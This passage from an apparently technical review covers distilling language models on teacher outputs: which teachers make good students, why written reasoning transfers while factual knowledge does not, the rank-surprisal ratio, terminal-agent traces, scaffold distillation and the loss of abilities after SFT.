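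Other remedies change what the student imitates. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke each training response into separate claims and had another model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. If it could not recall a claim consistently, the researchers removed that claim from the response. If too little of the response remained, they replaced it with a refusal.

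They also tested the cause directly by changing only which factual claims they kept in the training data. Every version had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 with refusals. The table shows how well Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of 500 people after training on each version.

| Share of factual claims known to the base model | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
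|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Every student trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This fits the blind-guess account. Once the data also contains confident answers about things the student doesn't know, not knowing something no longer predicts a refusal. Removing only some of the unknown claims may therefore achieve little, and the 50% version was in fact hardly more accurate than the 0% version.

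The full method raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell by half and the student refused 252 of the 500 requests. It also refused some harmless creative-writing tasks. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The simpler method of training on the base model's own answers to factual questions did not help, because the base model also makes things up. *PRISM* (2026) instead changes the SFT loss to control how confident the student becomes on tokens that depend on factual knowledge.

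### Written reasoning did transfer

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could close the gap in ability only with an enormous amount of data or better base models. By 2025, developers had both. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models on 800,000 examples, with no RL afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7%. R1, their teacher, scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a much larger model that did not write out long reasoning, scored 9.3%.

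DeepSeek also applied large-scale RL directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 steps. That model reached 47.0%, while a student of the same size trained on R1's output, including its written reasoning, reached 72.6%.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) then reproduced the effect with public data. The researchers had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, write solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million of these solutions. In their tests, this student scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. On AIME 2025, which they had not used for testing during development, the scores were 53.3% and 38.0%.

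Scores rose with each version of the project as the data grew and improved. A student trained on about 17,000 examples scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, one trained on 114,000 scored 29.3%, and one trained on a million scored 60.7%. Dataset size doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the choice of questions also changed between versions and the final version used a different teacher.

The same kind of training did not transfer factual knowledge. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested DeepSeek's students on factual recall. The 14-billion-parameter student, which had come within about ten points of R1 in competition mathematics, scored 5.2% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 5.1% for its base model and 28.5% for R1. On TriviaQA, an easier set, the student scored 58.6%, below its base model's 64.3%.

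### Why visible steps carry more than answers

A worked solution replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. If the teacher answers "What is 47 × 38?" with only "1786", the student has to learn to do the whole calculation within the fixed number of layers it can use before writing a token, and the example does little to help with 52 × 67. If the teacher instead writes that 47 × 40 is 1,880, that 47 × 2 is 94, and that the difference is 1,786, each number follows from earlier text by an operation the student may already be able to do, and the same method works on other problems. After training, the student can write its own intermediate results and build on them. It can't work out an obscure composer's birth year this way.

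An experiment with ten training examples shows how much the steps matter. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different versions of ten solved problems. The model's average score on five mathematics tests was 37.8% before training. Training on worked solutions raised it to 64.0%, while training on the answers alone lowered it to 8.3%. Worked solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 62.6%, almost as much as correct ones.

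Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, so this student must have been using abilities it already had. The worked solutions got it to write steps reliably, while the bare answers probably trained it to skip them. Yang and colleagues conclude that most gains from SFT on reasoning come from format. That explanation is less convincing for the OpenThoughts students, because their scores kept rising long after they had seen enough examples to learn a format.

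In larger datasets, correct final answers also mattered less than developers might expect. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none improved their students significantly. A later version of *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), a study of simple logic problems that many models get wrong, likewise found that a 32-billion-parameter student improved substantially after training on unchecked reasoning, although a student trained on checked reasoning did better.

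These results explain much of the contrast with 2023. ChatGPT's answers usually gave conclusions without the long working that led to them, and the 2023 datasets contained far fewer examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the final OpenThoughts dataset would contain eight times as much text as the largest one that Gudibande and colleagues used.

### Teachers with extra information, tools or search

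Written steps help only if they include what the teacher relied on. Suppose a teacher answers from a document that is missing from the student's prompt. The student can't derive the details, so it learns to produce similar details without a source, just as it did with birth years. The same happens if the teacher looks something up and the developers delete the search from the transcript. If they leave the search in, the student can learn to look things up, provided it has the same tool when deployed.

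Some teachers have no more factual knowledge than their students but do more computation. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied teachers made from a model and a scaffold, a program that calls the model many times, keeps track of the results and selects the next query. They trained students of the same size as the model on transcripts of the scaffold's work, to test whether the students could do as well as these teachers without a scaffold.

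The first tests used networks with about 680,000 parameters to write correctly nested brackets and solve small Sokoban puzzles. One scaffold checked each step with a verifier and went back when progress looked poor. Another, used only for Sokoban, ran A\* search, which explores the most promising positions first. Students trained from scratch on the transcripts did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Students fine-tuned from the original model stayed close to its level and well below the teacher.

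The researchers then varied the number of transcripts from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the proportion of ordinary solutions in the data, the source of the puzzles and the format of the transcripts. In every sweep, the student stayed below the teacher. Three other changes did narrow or close the gap:

- **A larger student.** With up to 11.5 million parameters, students matched and eventually exceeded the teacher.
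- **A simpler scaffold.** When the scaffold only deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error, a student of the original size matched it on familiar bracket sequences, though not fully on sequences with different bracket frequencies.
- **Longer written reasoning.** On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a model trained to write at least 19 of them did as well alone as with a scaffold. Models trained to write fewer did worse alone.

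Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a problem about graphs. The task is to decide whether a network of one-way links between $N$ points contains a route from $s$ to $t$. Each call to the model is a simple lookup of whether one point links directly to another. The scaffold makes at most $N^2$ such calls and keeps a list of the points it has reached, which is enough to find the answer. A student without the scaffold has to answer from the whole network at once.

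Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, every problem that a fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, which most researchers believe is not contained in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no fixed-depth student transformer can solve every route-finding problem in one pass, whatever its training data.

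A short chain of reasoning doesn't help. If the student writes $c\log_2 n$ tokens from an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, where $n$ is the length of the input, the number of possible chains is

$$|\Sigma|^{c\log_2 n}=n^{c\log_2|\Sigma|}.$$

The number of possible chains grows only polynomially with $n$, so a circuit of reasonable size can check them all in parallel with just two more layers. The argument fails for longer chains, which can give a transformer more computational power.

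The theorem concerns all inputs as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't prove that a student must fail on a five-by-five Sokoban grid. The students in the experiments also wrote out search transcripts, which may be longer than the chains the theorem covers. The backtracking scaffold had a verifier that estimated the chance of success from each position, while the student had to predict that chance itself. The missing verifier could account for some of that gap.

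In a competition mathematics test, the teacher was a scaffold without a verifier. It had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions independently, then combine them in stages into a final one. With 85 calls per problem, the scaffold solved 43.6% of problems. The model alone solved about 31%, and students of the same size levelled off near 36%. Updating more of the student's weights barely helped. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher, but a larger model probably also starts out better at mathematics. When the scaffold made only a few calls, the 1.7B student recovered most of the scaffold's gain over the model alone.

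A student of the same size can sometimes absorb a slow procedure, as Tomihari and Sato's student did. It trained only on the answers its teacher's slow sampling selected, whereas the students in the scaffold study had to reproduce the search itself. When a scaffold finds solutions the student could have written unaided, training on those solutions alone may transfer more of the scaffold's benefit.

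## Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

Guha and colleagues found that the model with the highest benchmark scores isn't always the best teacher. While building the OpenThoughts dataset, they compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. R1 was ahead by 9% on a programming test, 8% on graduate-level science questions and 23% on engineering entrance-exam problems. But students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions did better than those trained on R1's, by an average of 1.9% in programming and 2.6% in mathematics. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, after running more than 100 experiments on training data for agents that work at a computer's command line.

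Researchers have proposed several reasons. The student may be too small to learn what a strong teacher writes, the teacher's style may be unfamiliar, or the teacher may leave out steps the student needs.

### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked at the size of the student. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores on five tests. One comparison was between long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, which often reconsiders its steps, and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between a large teacher with 72 billion parameters and a small one with 3 billion. If $P$ is the student's average score after training, the two gaps are

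$$\Delta_{\text{long}}=P_{\text{long}}-P_{\text{short}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{large}}=P_{\text{large}}-P_{\text{small}}.$$

A negative gap means the student learned more from the shorter solutions or the smaller teacher. Li and colleagues call this pattern in small students the learnability gap.

| Student | Long minus short reasoning | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
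| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Students with 7 billion or more parameters did better with long reasoning, and smaller students did better with short reasoning. The size of the teacher mattered less for small students, and students with 3 billion parameters already did slightly better with the larger teacher. Differences of under a point mean little because AIME 2024, one of the five tests, has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves a student's average by 0.7 points.

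The student's earlier training matters as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, and base models generally had larger gaps than instruction-tuned ones. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher. A student can also pick up a teacher's habit of saying "wait" without being able to find the mistake that should follow. Li and colleagues found that training on long reasoning or a large teacher's solutions mostly changed how readily the student used words such as "wait" and "but".

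A small student benefited from difficult text when it made up a small share of the training data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 40.3 after training on long reasoning, 43.4 after training on short solutions, and 45.9 after training on one part long to four parts short. With a similar mixture of the large and small teachers' solutions, it scored 45.8, compared with less than 40 for either teacher alone.

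### Eleven teachers and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, January 2026) reports a larger comparison. Eleven reasoning models each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's solutions separately. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table shows nine of the teachers and three of the students, with average scores on four mathematics tests.

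| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
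| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 68.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 4.5 points higher when trained on responses from a 4-billion-parameter teacher than when trained on responses from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Across all five students, the rank correlation between the teacher's own score and the student's averaged only 0.23. The correlation between the teacher's size and the student's score was 0.01.

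Ability may still matter for teaching despite these low correlations. All eleven teachers scored at least 71, far above what the weaker students reached after training. Once a teacher can solve most of the training problems, further ability adds few correct solutions, and differences in how the teachers write can matter more.

### Why useful text is improbable but highly ranked

To find out which differences matter, Yang, Lai and colleagues measured how each teacher's text looked to the student before training. The surprisal of a token is the student's SFT loss at that position. Its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with the most likely token at 1. The rank-surprisal ratio of a whole solution is

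$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t},$$

and a lower value is better. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the total.

Suppose a solution has ten tokens, and at nine positions the student assigns 90% probability to the teacher's token. At the remaining position, which follows a calculation, the student assigns 60% to "So", 25% to "Therefore" and 10% to "Wait". The ratio depends on which token the teacher wrote there.

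| Teacher's token | Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio for all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 60% | 1 | 0.51 | 6.9 |
| "Wait" | 10% | 3 | 2.30 | 3.7 |
| An unusual symbol | 0.02% | 80 | 8.52 | 9.4 |

The student learns little from the first version because it already usually writes "So". The unusual symbol causes a large loss, but the student would have to learn a notation that it hardly ever uses in this position. "Wait" is already a plausible continuation for the student, though one it rarely produces, and training can make it common. Yang, Lai and colleagues describe such text as coming from a minor mode of the student's distribution, meaning a pattern that the student learned in pretraining but seldom produces.

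The ratio's average rank correlation with the students' final scores was 0.86, ignoring sign, compared with 0.59 for rank alone and 0.49 for surprisal alone. Surprisal does poorly because scores fall when it is either too low or too high. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 47.6 when trained on text from Magistral-Small (average surprisal 0.55), 52.0 with Qwen-3-8B (0.65), and 42.7 with GPT-OSS-20B (1.36).

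The correlation of 0.86 may be somewhat inflated. Each correlation is computed from only eleven datasets, and lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduces the figure to 0.70. The experiments cover mainly mathematics, and the researchers have no theory of why this ratio should work.

### Agents that skip the inspection

Agents make it easier to see what a teacher leaves out, because every command is recorded. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) turned Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks and kept about 8,100 that all four teachers had solved. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's successful attempts. Teachers and students used the same software to interact with the computer. The scores are success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks.

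| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Actions after a relevant inspection | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of the four agents but trained the strongest students, while the strongest agent trained the weakest. DeepSeek took more turns, so its students might have benefited from longer examples or from seeing more mistakes corrected. To test this, the researchers had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each and compared its shortest and longest successes. The longest had more turns containing errors, but the 32-billion-parameter student scored slightly lower when trained on them, at 12.7% against 13.9%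 for the shortest. The researchers also compared the four teachers on 1,700 tasks where none of them had triggered an error message. DeepSeek's student still led with 19.1%, while Opus's scored 10.5%.

Raoof and colleagues found that keeping attempts with more turns improved their training data. They also got better students by selecting tasks on which GPT-5 wrote longer responses, whereas Yang, Tao and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same tasks. The two studies' results are compatible if long attempts tend to come from harder tasks.

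Yang, Tao and colleagues instead attribute DeepSeek's success to how visibly it inspected files and checked its work. DeepSeek often listed a folder before creating a file in it, read a script before running it, and checked the output afterwards. The fourth column of the table measures part of this habit, as the share of actions that followed an inspection of a related file or folder. An expert agent can often guess what a file contains and edit it straight away, but a student that copies this has to make the same guess with less knowledge.

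The researchers tested this explanation by excluding from the loss any turns that only inspected or checked something. The student still saw these turns and their results in the training text but no longer learned to produce them. The 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Part of this drop could reflect less training, since about 40% of the turns were excluded. In a follow-up test, the researchers excluded the same number of turns each time but varied which ones. The student scored 19.7% when they excluded some of the inspections unrelated to any action, 19.1% when they excluded a random selection, and about 17.5% when they excluded some of the relevant inspections.

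Changing the teacher's instructions gave more direct evidence. The researchers told Opus to inspect the files thoroughly before making changes and collected new attempts at the same tasks. The share of its actions that followed a relevant inspection rose to 6.6%, and its 32-billion-parameter student improved from 15.4% to 19.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap with DeepSeek's student. Opus also solved 95.4% of the researchers' own tasks with the new instructions, up from 88.7%.

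Students could learn the habit even from failed attempts. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failures scored 16.1%, slightly more than the one trained on 8,100 of Opus's successes under the original instructions. The 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5% when trained on the failures, so it seems to have needed correct solutions as well.

### A short-spoken teacher on CL-bench

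*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) shows a similar problem with written reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents. Three teachers answered the same questions, and the students trained on their answers were tested on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks that depend on information in the prompt. The student scored 13.7% before training.

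| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning length | Student's median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 tokens | 4,109 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 tokens | 7,626 tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 tokens | 2,936 tokens |

Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher. Kimi-K3 got the best results with fairly brief reasoning, but its student learned to reason briefly without becoming as capable. In one example, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and gruffly refuses personal questions. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbour had one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed the personal part of the question. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student went through its instructions one by one in 408 tokens and dealt with both parts.

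With only three teachers, the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. Qwen3.8-2.4T belongs to the same model family as the student, so its style may also have been easier to learn.

### Rewriting the reasoning

If a strong teacher's writing doesn't suit the student, developers can keep its solutions and change the writing. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite R1's mathematical reasoning for a particular student. The rewriting model earned more reward when the student could predict the new steps without seeing R1's original, and when those steps led the student towards the same answer. It earned no reward if the rewritten text still contained part of an approach that R1 had tried and abandoned. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning did better in mathematics than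 students trained on the original, and also improved substantially on tests outside the training domain.

Before building the system, Luo and colleagues compared 10,000 of R1's solutions that contained failed steps with 10,000 that had none. Students trained on the clean solutions were generally more accurate and wrote shorter answers. Easier problems may explain some of this benefit, since R1's solutions to them probably contain fewer failed steps. But Wu and colleagues found that a teacher's original reasoning worked better than a polished version, so rewriting doesn't always help.

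*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of familiar style more directly by keeping a strong teacher's answers and replacing only its reasoning. A Qwen model learned to reconstruct the reasoning behind 10,000 of Qwen3.8-Max's answers, while a second model learned to distinguish the reconstructions from the original reasoning. The first model then wrote new reasoning for 5,000 coding-agent responses from Claude Fable 5. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on this data scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, both programming tests. A student trained on the same answers with Fable 5's own reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%.

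This is weak evidence that a familiar style helps. Wang is an independent researcher whose paper promotes a data service based on the method, and each score comes from a single training run. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning was also unstable. Its HumanEval+ score was 66.5% partway through training, ten points above the other student's, then fell to 33.5% before recovering.

It is also unclear what the experiment changed. Wang describes the Fable 5 reasoning as real but also writes that no provider releases the real reasoning. If that reasoning was a summary, the new reasoning may have helped by filling in missing steps. Style alone was not enough, because a student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers scored only 47.0% and 24.6%.

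### Capacity, style or missing steps

If capacity were the whole problem, larger students should lose less from a difficult teacher, and some evidence fits this. In the eleven-teacher study, the Qwen students with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters scored between 3 and 5 points lower with R1 as the teacher than with QwQ-32B, while the 14-billion-parameter student lost almost nothing. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which small students' performance fell sharply after training on even a little long reasoning.

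Other teachers were bad for students of every size. All five students scored between 10 and 13 points lower with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher than with QwQ-32B. In the terminal study, the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter students both scored about 5 points higher with DeepSeek as the teacher than with Opus. The teacher's size can't explain everything either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which studies distillation during pretraining, found that large teachers trained on less text sometimes produced better students than large teachers trained on more.

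Unfamiliar style is a plausible reason for GPT-OSS's poor results, because its text had especially high surprisal for the students. But training text also has to contain something the student can learn. For each problem, Yang, Lai and colleagues chose one solution from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 46.4 after training on the solutions with the lowest surprisal, only slightly more than the 45.7 it scored with random ones. It scored 53.2 after training on the solutions with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio, which was higher than its score with any single teacher's solutions.

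The evidence for the missing-steps explanation is strongest for agents, because telling the same teacher to inspect more produced a better student. This explanation also accounts for why longer text isn't always better. The inspections gave the student information it needed for its next action, while R1's abandoned approaches mostly didn't contribute to the answer. Two projects try to restore missing steps in written solutions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) deletes steps from complete solutions and trains a model to find and fill the gaps. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) is for teachers that reveal only a brief solution. It prompts the teacher separately for each step, with instructions to derive the step from the problem and correct the proposed answer if necessary.

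These explanations can all be partly right. A small student may need to see more of the intermediate steps than a large one, and it will also tend to assign low probability to text that skips several of them. Better experiments would vary one property at a time while keeping the teacher and the problems fixed, as in the Opus experiment.

### Choosing a teacher

The surest way to choose a teacher is to train a student on a sample from each candidate and compare the results. This is practical for a few teachers, but Raoof and colleagues needed 160 GPU-hours for each trial with 10,000 examples and an 8-billion-parameter student. The rank-surprisal ratio takes much less compute. It needs no training, and 200 solutions per teacher gave about the same correlation as 5,000.

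In a test with six candidate teachers, selecting by the ratio led to Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students, and it was the best teacher for three of them. But that model itself scored highest of the six, so picking the strongest model would have given the same result. The ratio's success at selecting individual solutions is better evidence that it adds information beyond the teacher's own score.

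Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a test that takes even less compute. Each candidate teacher explains in its own words what a problem is asking, and developers choose the teacher whose explanations give the student the lowest loss. The test doesn't use the loss on solutions, because the most valuable steps may be the ones the student predicts poorly. They tried it with six teachers, fine-tuning one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 1,000 solutions from each. QwQ-32B's explanations gave the lowest loss, and its solutions trained the best student, with an average score of 43.6%. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B trained the worst, at 14.7% and 14.5%. The loss on the first part of the teachers' reasoning didn't predict these results.

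The low score with Qwen3.6-27B shows that a teacher from the student's own family can still be a poor choice. However, the researchers limited solutions to 16,384 tokens, which could have cut off the solutions of teachers that reason for longer. Teacher rankings also vary between studies. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus came second of six in this study, but it was the worst of the eleven teachers for every student that Yang, Lai and colleagues trained.

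Selection can also happen while the teacher is writing. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student first trains on a few of the teacher's solutions. It then scores alternative continuations as the teacher produces them, and the teacher continues from the one to which the student assigns higher probability. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) starts from the student's failed solutions. A teacher locates the step where the student went wrong and writes several corrections. The method keeps correct ones whose first steps the student is most likely to reproduce. Both methods favor text the student is likely to produce, but they also discard solutions with wrong answers.

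None of these tests measures whether a teacher's text damages abilities outside the training data. The choice of tasks can also matter more than the choice of teacher. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, the source of the tasks made more difference than any other decision about the data.

### Where stronger teachers do help

Stronger teachers help most when the student is capable enough to learn from their responses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-32B gained 6.5 points from the larger teacher and 13.7 from long reasoning. In the eleven-teacher study, the teacher's own score predicted the student's performance better for the largest student (a correlation of 0.49) than for the smallest (close to zero). Large differences in ability between teachers also matter, as with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The 14-billion-parameter student reached only 68.8 with Magistral-Small and 54.1 with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus,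 the two lowest-scoring teachers of the eleven, compared with about 77 with the best teachers.

A strong teacher is also more useful on hard problems, because it can solve some that a weaker one can't. The terminal study excluded this advantage by using only tasks that all four teachers had solved. A developer who kept every successful solution would get more examples from a stronger teacher, especially on difficult tasks. Selecting solutions to suit the student can't make up for missing ones. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and drops any problem the teacher can't solve.

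A better teacher's influence may also show up only on unfamiliar tasks. Wu and colleagues continued training two of their CL-bench students with RL. The student taught by GLM-5.2 rose from 19.8% to 24.5%, and the one taught by the stronger Qwen3.8-2.4T rose from 22.8% to 24.6%, nearly closing the gap. But on CL-bench Life, a related test based on everyday situations, GLM's student scored 9.1% after RL and Qwen's scored 13.8%.

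## Loss of existing abilities after training on another model's text

Training on a teacher's answers can also damage student abilities unrelated to the training data. To measure this, researchers in May 2026 took several pairs of models and fine-tuned each student on its teacher's answers to ordinary chat prompts from Alpaca. They used LoRA, which freezes the student's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of olympiad problems.

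The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, although the loss varied widely between pairs. Students lost more on the harder levels of MATH-500. The damage seems to affect extended reasoning most, since a mathematics problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning and an MMLU answer is a single token. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

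### Four explanations for the damage

The researchers first considered whether a student infers a weak teacher's ability from its chat answers and then performs at that level. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. Weaker teachers tended to cause larger losses, but a line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally capable. Most of the trend came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics.

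Another possible explanation, that surprising text changes the weights erratically, fit the results poorly. The perplexity of the teacher's answers, a measure based on their average surprisal to the student, correlated only weakly with the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

To test whether training had simply added noise to the weights, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's, labelled "mode B". With the mode A label in the prompt, the students solved problems as well as before. They did worse only in mode B, so the ability was still there, whereas noise should have made them worse in every context.

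The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it isn't good at using. By style they mean habits such as the order of steps, the notation and the way a model checks its work. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with LaTeX and markdown formatting, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Several results support this explanation:

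- **Recovery from chat.** Further training on a few of the student's own earlier answers to generic chat prompts usually restored most of its performance. These answers could hardly have retaught it mathematics.
- **Prefilling.** The researchers started the damaged Qwen student's solutions with text from the original Qwen. This helped the student much faster than it helped Llama models, so the borrowed text wasn't just giving away part of the solution.
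- **Number lists.** These contain no reasoning to imitate, which would explain why they did so little harm.
- **Separate reasoning.** Some Qwen3 models can switch their reasoning on or off. Students lost less when they trained on the teacher's answers with reasoning off and took the tests with it on.

The researchers also tried putting examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removing them for the test. This reduced the loss of existing abilities more in some student models than in others.

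As a control, the researchers trained students on their own answers. This did little harm, even when the students had been told to write the answers like a pirate. Only IFEval scores fell, because that test directly penalises some effects of the pirate style. The pirate answers were off-policy, since the student wouldn't normally write that way, but they still came from the same model. Because pirate talk is also an unfamiliar style, unfamiliarity can explain the harm from another model's text only if the harm comes from changing how the student reasons rather than its vocabulary.

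Recovery was sometimes incomplete, so style doesn't explain all of the damage. With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged 30-billion-parameter Qwen student came closer to its original score but didn't reach it. RL did not consistently restore performance either. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student trained by updating all its weights did worse in both modes, and training it on its own answers only partly repaired the damage.

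### Why learning one thing disturbs another

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses earlier abilities during new training. The SFT loss covers only the training prompts, but the student uses the same weights to answer every prompt. An update that changes how the student writes chat can therefore change how it writes a proof, and nothing in the loss counteracts this. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If the training data contains only the new behaviour, the loss is lowest when the old behaviour's share of the mixture is zero, even though the model could represent both.

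Training on a student's own text limits how far its behaviour has to move. Suppose the student's original distribution is $p_0$, and it gives a response from the set $S$ of correct ones with probability $p_0(S)$. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p_0(S).$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ keeps the relative probabilities of the student's own correct responses. Sampling from the student and discarding the wrong answers gives this distribution. If the student is right 25% of the time, the distance is $\ln 4\approx1.4$. If a teacher always writes one correct response that the student would write once in a million attempts, imitating the teacher gives the same perfect score, but the distance is $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$.

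*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a version of this result. It also shows that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the model closest to the original among those that always answer correctly. Real neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

### Two comparisons with reinforcement learning

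Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or RL. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. As RL improved performance on the new task, the benchmark scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

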